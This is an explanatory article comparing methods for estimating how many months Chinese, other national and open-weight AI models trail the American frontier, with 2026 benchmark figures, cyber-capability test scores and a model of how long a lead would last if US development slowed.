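A kilowatt-hour was the same in 1949 as in 1990, so it is easy to look up when the United States last generated as little electricity per person as another country does now. AI models have exact release dates, but their capability has no such unit and is measured with tests, most of which are useful for only a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, though the second model was much better than the first. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older and much easier test.

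To express a lag in months, researchers need a way to compare models that were given different tests, and a rule for deciding which earlier model the trailing one has matched. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, compares models on thousands of tasks. A third method compares dates one test at a time, without a common scale.

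### Matching scores on a combined index

The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It relies on many models having taken several of the same tests. In an invented example, model A scores 80 percent on test 1 and 50 percent on test 2, while model B scores 80 percent on test 2 but never took test 1. A did worse on test 2, so that test is harder, and B outscored A on it, so B is the better model. B would therefore probably score above 80 percent on test 1.

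The index makes this exact with the formula

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's slope, which sets how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent. If both tests in the example have the same slope, B should score 94 percent on test 1.

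Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two real tests that are equally difficult, at 145.4 on the index, but have different slopes.

| Model's index score | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same ten-point improvement adds 20 percentage points on one test and 47 on the other, so a difference in scores on a single test is a poor guide to the difference in capability.

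Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing values that fit the known scores. It doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores alone. The scores don't fully determine the scale, because adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention.

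Epoch AI measures China's lag by taking the best Chinese score on each day since 2023 and finding the American frontier model that it matches. Scores within one point count as equal. The lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model matched until May 2024. The lag was close to its minimum in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 scored higher than o1-mini, an American model from the previous September, but lower than o1, from December.

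Epoch AI describes this lag as the time since the leading American model was last no better than the Chinese one. But the 14-month lag in May 2024 runs from GPT-4's release, when an American model first reached the Chinese model's level. The choice of starting point matters a lot when the best American score is barely rising, as in the year after GPT-4. Counting from the last day at that level would cut the May 2024 lag from 14 months to about two, and the lag for R1 from four months to one. A backward-looking lag starts when the leader first reaches a level, so 14 months is right by that definition, though it includes a year in which the best American score hardly rose.

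The index also assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues say this is untrue and that they assumed it for simplicity. In their data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding test and worse on one involving images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. A country's lag could likewise be short in mathematics and long in programming. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* offers separate indices for such fields.

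### Scoring models task by task

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro, an open-weight model from DeepSeek, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method comes from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students by their answers to questions of varying difficulty. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task in a benchmark as an exam question. The chance that a model solves a task is

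p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. Epoch AI's index comes from the same theory, but CAISI scores single tasks instead of whole benchmarks, and it has no slope. It assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well.

CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The five fields have equal weight, as do the benchmarks within each field. CAISI then converted θ into points, on a scale where an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task.

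| Model | Score | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | ± 46 |

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a day before V4 Pro, is 460 points ahead. That is 2.3 steps of 200 points, and 3 to the power of 2.3 is about 12.5, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are 12.5 times as high. (In a later report, CAISI gives the scale as 400 points for a tenfold increase, which would make it about 14 times.)

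Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the effect on success rates depends on how hard the task is. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, a success rate of 93 percent. On a task that V4 Pro solves 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 58 percent of the time. On one that V4 Pro solves 95 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 can gain less than five percentage points, so easy tests can make two very different models look almost the same.

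The eight-month lag comes from comparing dates. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI also drew one straight trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese models, and the two lines are also about eight months apart.

A gap of 460 points over eight months means that the frontier rose by about 57 points a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's margin of error of 28 points equals about half a month. Including GPT-5.5's margin raises this to about 0.7 months. The conversion is rough because new models don't raise the frontier at a steady rate. For example, the same arithmetic puts Claude Opus 4.6 four and a half months behind GPT-5.5, though Anthropic released it only two and a half months before GPT-5.5 came out.

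### Which tests should count?

The choice of tests makes a much larger difference. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek's tests imply a lag of two months, while CAISI's imply eight. That six-month difference is about twelve times V4 Pro's margin of error.

The results of the nine benchmarks that CAISI lists for V4 Pro show where the difference comes from.

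| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 90% |
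| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

V4 Pro is at least 33 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the first three benchmarks and at most seven behind on the other six. It beats Claude Opus 4.6 on four of those six. DeepSeek's report included none of the first three benchmarks.

CAISI's weighting makes the three benchmarks with the large gaps count for more. Cybersecurity and abstract reasoning each have only one benchmark in the table, so each of those benchmarks gets a fifth of the weight. PortBench shares the fifth for software engineering with one other benchmark. If CAISI's rule applied to just these nine benchmarks, the three with the large gaps would carry half the weight, while each mathematics benchmark would carry a fifteenth. Someone who cares mostly about mathematics could weight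 the same results differently and get a much shorter lag.

Critics also object that outsiders can't check some of the tests. CAISI built both CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench, and PortBench is not public. A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News, in the discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, suggested that DeepSeek may have tuned its model to public tests, leaving it weaker on unfamiliar tasks, or that an American agency may have found American models to be best on tests that only it can run. The commenter leaned towards the first explanation but thought that a Chinese evaluator might well reach the opposite conclusion. Tests of AI agents depend on a lot of software around the model, and an evaluator can unintentionally bias the result by overlooking bugs that hurt only some models.

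CAISI uses private tests because developers can't have trained on them. It also says that it committed to its benchmarks in advance instead of choosing them by their results, and that it gave the models comparable software and computing budgets. To check for errors in its setup, it reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond.

These are good precautions, but they don't answer every objection. An evaluator can commit in advance to tests that happen to favour one side, and a correct setup on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, doesn't rule out a fault in the agent tests. V4 Pro's cybersecurity score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks.

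Two other results support CAISI's estimate, however. On ARC-AGI-2, which comes from the ARC Prize Foundation rather than the government, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by nearly as much as on CAISI's own tests. Epoch AI used different benchmarks from CAISI and also matched V4 Pro to GPT-5. Its September 2026 data put V4 Pro at 149.24, less than a point below GPT-5. Eight months is therefore a better estimate than two, at least for performance across many fields.

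### Crossing thresholds on one test at a time

The third method needs no formula for capability. *How far behind are open models?* sets thresholds on each of its 17 benchmarks, usually at every 5 percent. For each threshold that both closed and open-weight models have passed, it measures the time between the first closed model to pass and the first open-weight model to pass. This gives about 110 measurements of the lag, which was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has been larger since.

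A model that improves by a large amount can close several gaps of different lengths at once. In the discussion below the analysis, a reader asked what would happen if V4 Pro officially scored 40 percent on ARC-AGI-2. It would pass its highest thresholds about five months after closed models first reached them, in November 2025. But it would also pass lower thresholds that Grok 4, from the American company xAI, had reached in July, and those would count as gaps of about nine months. Similarly, one of the measurements for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 is ten months, though the model was less than ten months behind. Each measurement records how long a gap lasted before an open model closed it, so not all of them show how far behind the newest open model is.

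The method also favours lucky scores. Test results vary somewhat from run to run, and the first model to cross a threshold is more likely than usual to have had a good run, so the group with more models tested has an advantage. Suppose that several closed and open models would all average 48 percent on a test whose random error has a standard deviation of 3 points. Each has a 25 percent chance of scoring 50 or more. If the evaluator tests five closed models and one open one, there is a 77 percent chance that at least one closed model reaches 50. The closed group will usually seem to get there first, although the models are equally good. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, so this bias probably makes the measured lag too long.

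Missing results can also distort the gap. If nobody tested the model that would have crossed a threshold first, the measured lag starts or ends too late. The analysis leaves out a threshold when an important model is missing and would probably have changed the gap. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made most of these judgements, and the human authors overruled some of them, always to include more data. By their own audit, only six of the 17 benchmarks have scores that a single independent evaluator produced under comparable conditions.

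The lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks, compared with four to six on public ones, may be somewhat overestimated. To keep their questions secret, some evaluators run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions occasionally perform worse than the originals. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, which could raise the scores of OpenAI's models and make closed models reach score thresholds too early.

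Threshold crossing is easier to check than the two statistical methods, because anyone can verify a single measurement by looking up two scores and two dates. Its weakness is that the average depends on which benchmarks have scores for enough models.

### Why eight points can mean four months

A rough alternative is to skip the matching and divide a gap in points by the frontier's speed, as Ho and colleagues do. In their data, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on an early version of the index, and the ten best models were within 0.2 units of each other. That puts the tenth-best model about four months behind the best.

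The frontier's rate of progress is uncertain. In an analysis of models up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. The 90 percent interval is 13 to 18 points a year, so an 8-point gap could be a lag of about five to seven and a half months.

Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points between the best open-weight and closed models from January to May 2026. At 14 points a year, that gap would be about seven months, but Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months.

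Most of the difference comes from a generous rule for ties. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch AI randomly resamples them many times, recalculating the index each time. An open model counts as level with an earlier closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of these trials, even if it scores lower in the rest. If Epoch AI required the open model to score higher outright, the average lag would be six months.

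The frontier's recent speed accounts for the remaining month or so. The leading score stayed near 150 from August to mid-November 2025, then rose by about nine points in just over five months, a pace of more than 20 points a year. At that pace, gaining eight points takes less than five months.

Both effects appear in the scores from 23 April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.35. The best open-weight model at the time was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 151.60. The table shows three ways to convert that 7.75-point gap into months. The last row uses a simplified version of Epoch AI's rule, which treats any lead of less than three points as a tie.

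| How the lag is calculated | Kimi K2.6's lag |
|---|---|
| Gap in points, divided by 14 points a year | 6.6 months |
| Time since a closed model first scored higher (Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025) | 5.2 months |
| Time since a closed model was first at least three points ahead (GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026) | 2.6 months |

Epoch AI also notes that 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. That interval is more than twice the reported lag for the same number of points, partly because it is counted from GPT-5's release and so includes the three months when the frontier did not advance.

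Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that every new result feeds into one joint calculation, so a model's score can change without any change in the model. By September 2026, Epoch AI had raised GPT-5.5 Pro's score to 161.71 and lowered Kimi K2.6's to 151.00. These revisions widened the April gap between them from 7.75 points to 10.7, or from 6.6 months to 9.2 at 14 points a year. But Gemini 3 Pro was still the first closed model to score higher than Kimi K2.6, so the lag in the table's second row stayed at 5.2 months. A lag based on matching dates is therefore steadier, as long as the models keep their order.

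Epoch AI's two headline lags, seven months for China and four for open-weight models, are not directly comparable, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The China figure is an average since 2023 and treats only scores within one point as ties, while the open-weight figure covers five months of 2026 and uses a looser rule for ties. The groups also differed more in the past. *How far behind are open models?* found that Chinese open models lagged notably further than open models in general until July 2024, when the American company Meta released its open-weight Llama 3.1. Since then, the two lags have been almost the same.

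Epoch AI thinks its four-month estimate may be too short, partly because open models tend to do worse on private tests. The index also covers only models with enough public results, and leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models.

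## How far behind the American frontier are other countries now?

In early December 2026, the best Chinese models open to the public were probably three to seven months behind the best American ones. The lag is near the short end of that range on tests of general ability and near the long end on tests of hacking skill. Figures for other countries are older and rougher.

The newest estimate, from 3 December, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale over time. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

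The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that. A country can therefore look a month closer or further away depending on the date of measurement.

Raschka compared open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models' parameters, the open-weight lag would eventually look much longer, even if the models were just as good.

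### Did Kimi K3 erase the American lead?

Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026, 37 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and a week after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 took first place in Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. It scored 1,679, ahead of Fable 5 at 1,631 and Sol at 1,618, according to Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave chinese dominate open frontier models*.

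Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* was typical of the headlines. American officials and companies had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, and Axios suggested that this lead might have disappeared. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

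K3 ranks first on Arena, but its lead is small. Arena scores work like chess ratings, so K3's 48-point lead over Fable 5 means that voters prefer its work about 57 times in 100. Moonshot's own results were mixed. Of the 35 benchmarks scaling01 counted, K3 beat Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested cybersecurity. In Epoch AI's first results on FrontierMath, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

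A week after the release, two government bodies, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), published tests of K3's hacking skills. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards turning each into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2 percent, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models reached the most serious stage, which gives an attacker control of the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did not reach it on any.

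The institutes also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models had succeeded in six and seven out of ten.

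The test was small, and the institutes called it preliminary. They also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to see what the models could do at their best. The public versions refuse more, while K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so the difference in what an ordinary user could get from the models is smaller than the gap between 76 and 32.

These scores show that K3 was well behind, but not by how many months. Estimates of the lag varied with the index: scaling01 calculated 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's main index and, from preliminary scores, 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where K3 is strong. scaling01 therefore treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness and relies on Epoch AI's index for general ability.

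Other observers relied more on judgement. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put the lag at four months or more, with a best guess of six. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) took the joint test to show a lag of about six months in cyber skills. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, he put China six to eight months behind overall.

K3 had caught up in some kinds of programming, but the headlines were wrong about its overall ability. It fell from third on Artificial Analysis's ranking in July to ninth by mid-September, after new releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The gap had also widened again after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

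### The lag in hacking skills

In July, AISI also published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which converts cyber results into months. AISI found that two Chinese models, DeepSeek's V4 Pro (released in April) and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (released in June), were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. In its internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

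In the first part of the study, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks ranged from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The lag was longer on simulated attacks, where a model has to plan and carry out many steps by itself. The main test was the 32-step attack that K3 was later tested on, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when new. V4 Pro was more than seven months behind on this test, so AISI's headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits V4 Pro.

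AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going. The simulated networks have no defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

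The study also provides little evidence about the largest recent advance. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has recorded. GLM-5.2 came out two months later, but AISI matched it to models from before the jump. A model can be only four months behind and still be missing a large advance, which helps explain why K3 did so badly on ExploitBench.

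Epoch AI has since measured a newer model with its own cyber index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August, was the best open-weight model and matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. That lag is near the top of AISI's range, but Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the lag may not have grown since July.

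### Estimates from the autumn

For general ability, the autumn estimates were mostly shorter. A report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. Zhang Yaqin estimated a gap of two to three months, or about one generation of models.

By late November, some reports predicted that the lag would grow. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but missed the date, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The article's unnamed sources blamed American measures against distillation and said that new limits on computing power could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it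 lost its computing power abroad.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. This is a forecast, so it doesn't contradict Raschka's figure of three months. The gap could reach nine months without a collapse in Chinese research. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out, so it would be enough for Chinese companies to go seven months without releasing anything better. But they were still releasing models, and Z.ai brought out GLM-5.4, a smaller model than the delayed one, on 23 November.

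The table lists the main estimates from 2026.

| Who | When | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the American frontier, five fields | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January–May | Best open-weight with best closed models, general index | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with closed models, hacking tasks | 4–7 months |
| scaling01 | July | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis's main index | 1.2–1.6 months |
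| scaling01 | July | Kimi K3, Epoch AI's general index | 4.4–5.3 months |
| thezvi | July | Kimi K3, overall judgement | at least 4, probably 6 months |
| McGuire, in CFR | July | China with the United States, overall judgement | 6–8 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September | Chinese open-weight models with the American frontier | 4 months |
| Zhang, in China Daily | October | China with the United States, overall judgement | 2–3 months |
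| Barry | by November | GLM-5.3 with closed models, hacking tasks | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models, general index | 3 months |

Raschka's figure is the most recent, but it comes from an Artificial Analysis index, and Moonshot's models have scored relatively well on those. Raschka found that K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published the model's parameters in late July, while scaling01 put it about five months behind on Epoch AI's index. If the two indices still differ by as much, K3.1 Pro is also about five months behind on Epoch AI's.

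### How can 3 percent be seven months?

China looks much closer when the gap is reported as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The analysts lowered their estimate to about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Stanford put the gap at 2.7 percent in March.

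A gap of a few percent on Epoch AI's index can equal many months. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025, scored 145.05. The best American model at the time, GPT-5 Pro, scored 150.34, only 3.6 percent more. But OpenAI's o3 had passed K2 Thinking's score in April, almost seven months earlier.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, gives recent scores of 163 for Fable 5 and 158 for K3, a difference of about 3 percent. The percentage is small because the scale starts far below any model that people now use. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 125.76 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so almost two and a half years of progress at the frontier raised the score by just 19 percent, or one percent every month and a half. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, the five-point difference between Fable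 5 and K3 amounts to a little over four months of progress.

Percentage gaps depend heavily on the test, as V4 Pro's results did. CAISI compared K2 Thinking with GPT-5 in November 2025. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test on which all the leading models do well, K2 Thinking scored 89.3 percent and GPT-5 scored 89.8 percent. On Cybench, a hacking test, K2 Thinking scored 40.0 percent and GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent. K2 Thinking scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests.

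Percentages from different sources can't be combined to show a trend either. Comparing Stanford's 2.7 percent for March with Bloomberg Intelligence's 9 percent for May would make the American lead appear to have more than tripled in two months, but Bloomberg Intelligence's own series shows the gap falling during 2026. Stanford used Arena scores, and a 39-point lead on Arena means that voters choose the American model about 56 times in 100.

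Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of China's gap fell from 15 percent early in 2026 to 3 percent in the autumn, a drop of four-fifths. Estimates of the lag in months fell by much less. AISI's went from 6–10 months to 4–7, and its newer figure covers only hacking. The percentages are useful for judging whether a customer would notice a difference between two models, but they are a poor guide to how long one country would need to repeat another's work.

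A lag in months can hide differences between fields too. In *GLM-5.3 (max)*, Artificial Analysis ranks GLM-5.3 eighth of 181 comparable models on its general index, but the model is more than half a year behind in hacking. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models can be better than foreign ones at tasks in Chinese, but are weaker at demanding reasoning and at using software tools.

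### Models that companies keep to themselves

All these estimates date a model from its public release, although its developer may have been using it for months by then. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but didn't release it widely. The public got Fable 5, which scaling01 considers about equally capable, on 9 June, 105 days after Anthropic's staff first had Mythos Preview.

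The delay between a model's internal use and its public release can greatly change the measured lag. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index. That was a little under five months after Fable 5's release, but more than eight months after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. If the two Anthropic models are about equal, eight months is closer to the time Moonshot needed to catch up with what Anthropic had built.

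Counting unreleased models doesn't always make a lag longer. K3 never reached the level of Mythos Preview, so scaling01 matched it to weaker models that were already public, and counting Mythos Preview would not have changed the lag. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, and if companies in both countries waited equally long to release them, the delays would cancel out. scaling01 thinks that American companies spend longer on safety tests, which could add about a month to the true lag, and that they were holding back their strongest models in July because the release rules were unclear. Nobody outside the companies can check how much the delays differ between the two countries.

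### South Korea, France, Britain, Canada and Israel

Most estimates cover only China and the United States, but Microsoft's AI Diffusion Report covers all seven countries that it credits with frontier-level models. The table gives the lag of each country's best model, as Campus Technology reported it.

| Country | Months behind the frontier |
|---|---|
| United States | 0 |
| China | 5.3 |
| South Korea | 5.9 |
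| France | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 7.7 |
| Canada | 7.8 |
| Israel | 11.6 |

Microsoft compared each country's best model with the best in the world. The United States has the frontier model, so its lag is zero by definition. Campus Technology doesn't name the models or the tests, or explain how Microsoft converted the results into months. Without those details, the decimals are hard to trust, and the half-month gap between China and South Korea could easily be due to the choice of tests.

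Epoch AI's data allow a rough check of Microsoft's seven-month figure for France. Mistral Medium 3, a French model from May 2025, scored 134.88. OpenAI's o1-mini had passed that score almost eight months earlier, in September 2024. But Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the French model runs from about 125 to 136. If the true score were at the bottom of that range, the model would be no better than GPT-4 was in March 2023, and the lag would be almost 26 months. China's lag is easier to estimate because many Chinese models have scores on many tests.

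The table also dates from late 2025, before the release of K3 and most of the other models in this section. If one of these countries has released nothing better since, its lag is now about a year longer. South Korea's lag could therefore be anywhere from a few months to a year and a half.

Britain's position depends on whether Google DeepMind's models count as British. The company has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and Epoch AI's data list its models under both countries. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 in November 2025, higher than any earlier model. If Gemini counts as British, Britain was then at the frontier, ahead of all other American models. Microsoft's figure of 7.7 months for Britain and Epoch AI's finding that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States make sense only if Gemini counts as American.

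According to CFR, the White House said that Moonshot had trained its K3 model on American chips in Thailand. K3 still counts as Chinese because Moonshot is a Chinese company.

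## Would the lag last if the leader slowed down?

Measuring K3's lag at a few months means counting the whole model as Chinese work, regardless of what American chips and models contributed to it. That is fine for comparing products, but it can mislead anyone predicting what would happen if American companies slowed down, because part of the American contribution would then shrink.

Pacing means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than possible. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that people who favour pacing should ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down.

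Suppose two countries have each trailed the leader by exactly seven months for years. One does all its own research, and the other copies the leader's models. If the leader stops, both reach its level seven months later. The first country then moves ahead, while the second stops too because it has nothing left to copy.

### How long would the lead last?

Let L be the lead, in months of the leader's normal progress. Let v be the follower's speed and s the leader's reduced speed, both as fractions of the leader's normal speed. Each month the follower advances by v and the leader by s, so the lead shrinks by v − s. The follower catches up after

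L / (v − s) months

or never, if v is no greater than s.

Epoch AI puts China's average lag since 2023 at seven months, so L = 7. A follower whose lag stays the same is moving as fast as the leader, so v = 1. The leader could stop for seven months before losing its lead, or run at half speed for 14 months. If the follower's speed drops to 0.5 once the leader stops, because there is less to copy, the leader could stop for 14 months.

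| Follower's speed (v) | Leader stops (s = 0) | Leader at quarter speed (s = 0.25) | Leader at half speed (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 months | 9.3 months | 14 months |
| 0.75 | 9.3 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 0.5 | 14 months | 28 months | never |

The result is just as sensitive to L. Using the 93 days that Raschka measured in early December would make L about three months and cut all the times in the table by more than half.

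The formula also assumes that v is constant, but the follower would probably slow down gradually, because it could still copy the leader's existing models after the leader stopped. If half of the follower's speed comes from copying, and that half shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap, the follower would catch up after almost ten months.

There is good reason to expect v to fall at least somewhat. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals for American regulation, argues for a US slowdown partly on the grounds that it would slow China too. Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

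### What China develops itself and what it gets from the United States

How far v would fall depends on where Chinese capability comes from. tilmanr and Schaeffer divide it into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own computing power, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, researchers who return from the United States, purchased training environments (practice tasks for AI models), and Chinese developers' use of American models to help with their work.

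They pay most attention to distillation, which may contribute a lot and which they consider relatively easy to fix. A developer distils a model by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. American companies restrict access from China, but SCSP describes relay services, called transfer stations, that pass requests to American models and hide their origin.

Anthropic says four Chinese companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes more than 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The counts cover different periods, and nobody has independently verified the allegations.

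Even if the counts are right, they are a poor guide to how much each company gained. Moonshot, which makes the best open-weight model, had about an eighth as many exchanges as Alibaba, and DeepSeek had far fewer than either. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores can't separate China's own progress from gains from distillation.

The accusations about K3 have a similar problem. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model without detection (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). But K3 came out only five weeks after Fable 5, so copying Fable probably helped only in the last stage of K3's training. Moonshot could have copied older models for longer.

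Fedasiuk thinks many people in Washington overestimate the importance of distillation. DeepSeek's R1 was efficient mainly because of a change in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and Moonshot developed its own method for making many AI agents work together. Fedasiuk concludes that stopping the distillation campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not end it. He also doubts that distillation is easy to prevent, since any customer who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data.

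Chinese companies could keep using smuggled or rented American chips even if American research stopped. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expected that losing its computing power abroad would at least double the time between its major releases. If each release still brought the same improvement, the company's speed, v, would at least halve, but because of enforcement rather than pacing.

Espionage could make this calculation irrelevant, because stealing the leader's newest model would immediately reduce L to zero. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) argues that American companies' security is too weak for them to rely on their lead. In July, a cybersecurity startup called Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts, and a government could presumably do more. It is not known how much China has already stolen, or how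 much Chinese developers gain from using American models in their daily work.

### How do labs with little computing power keep up?

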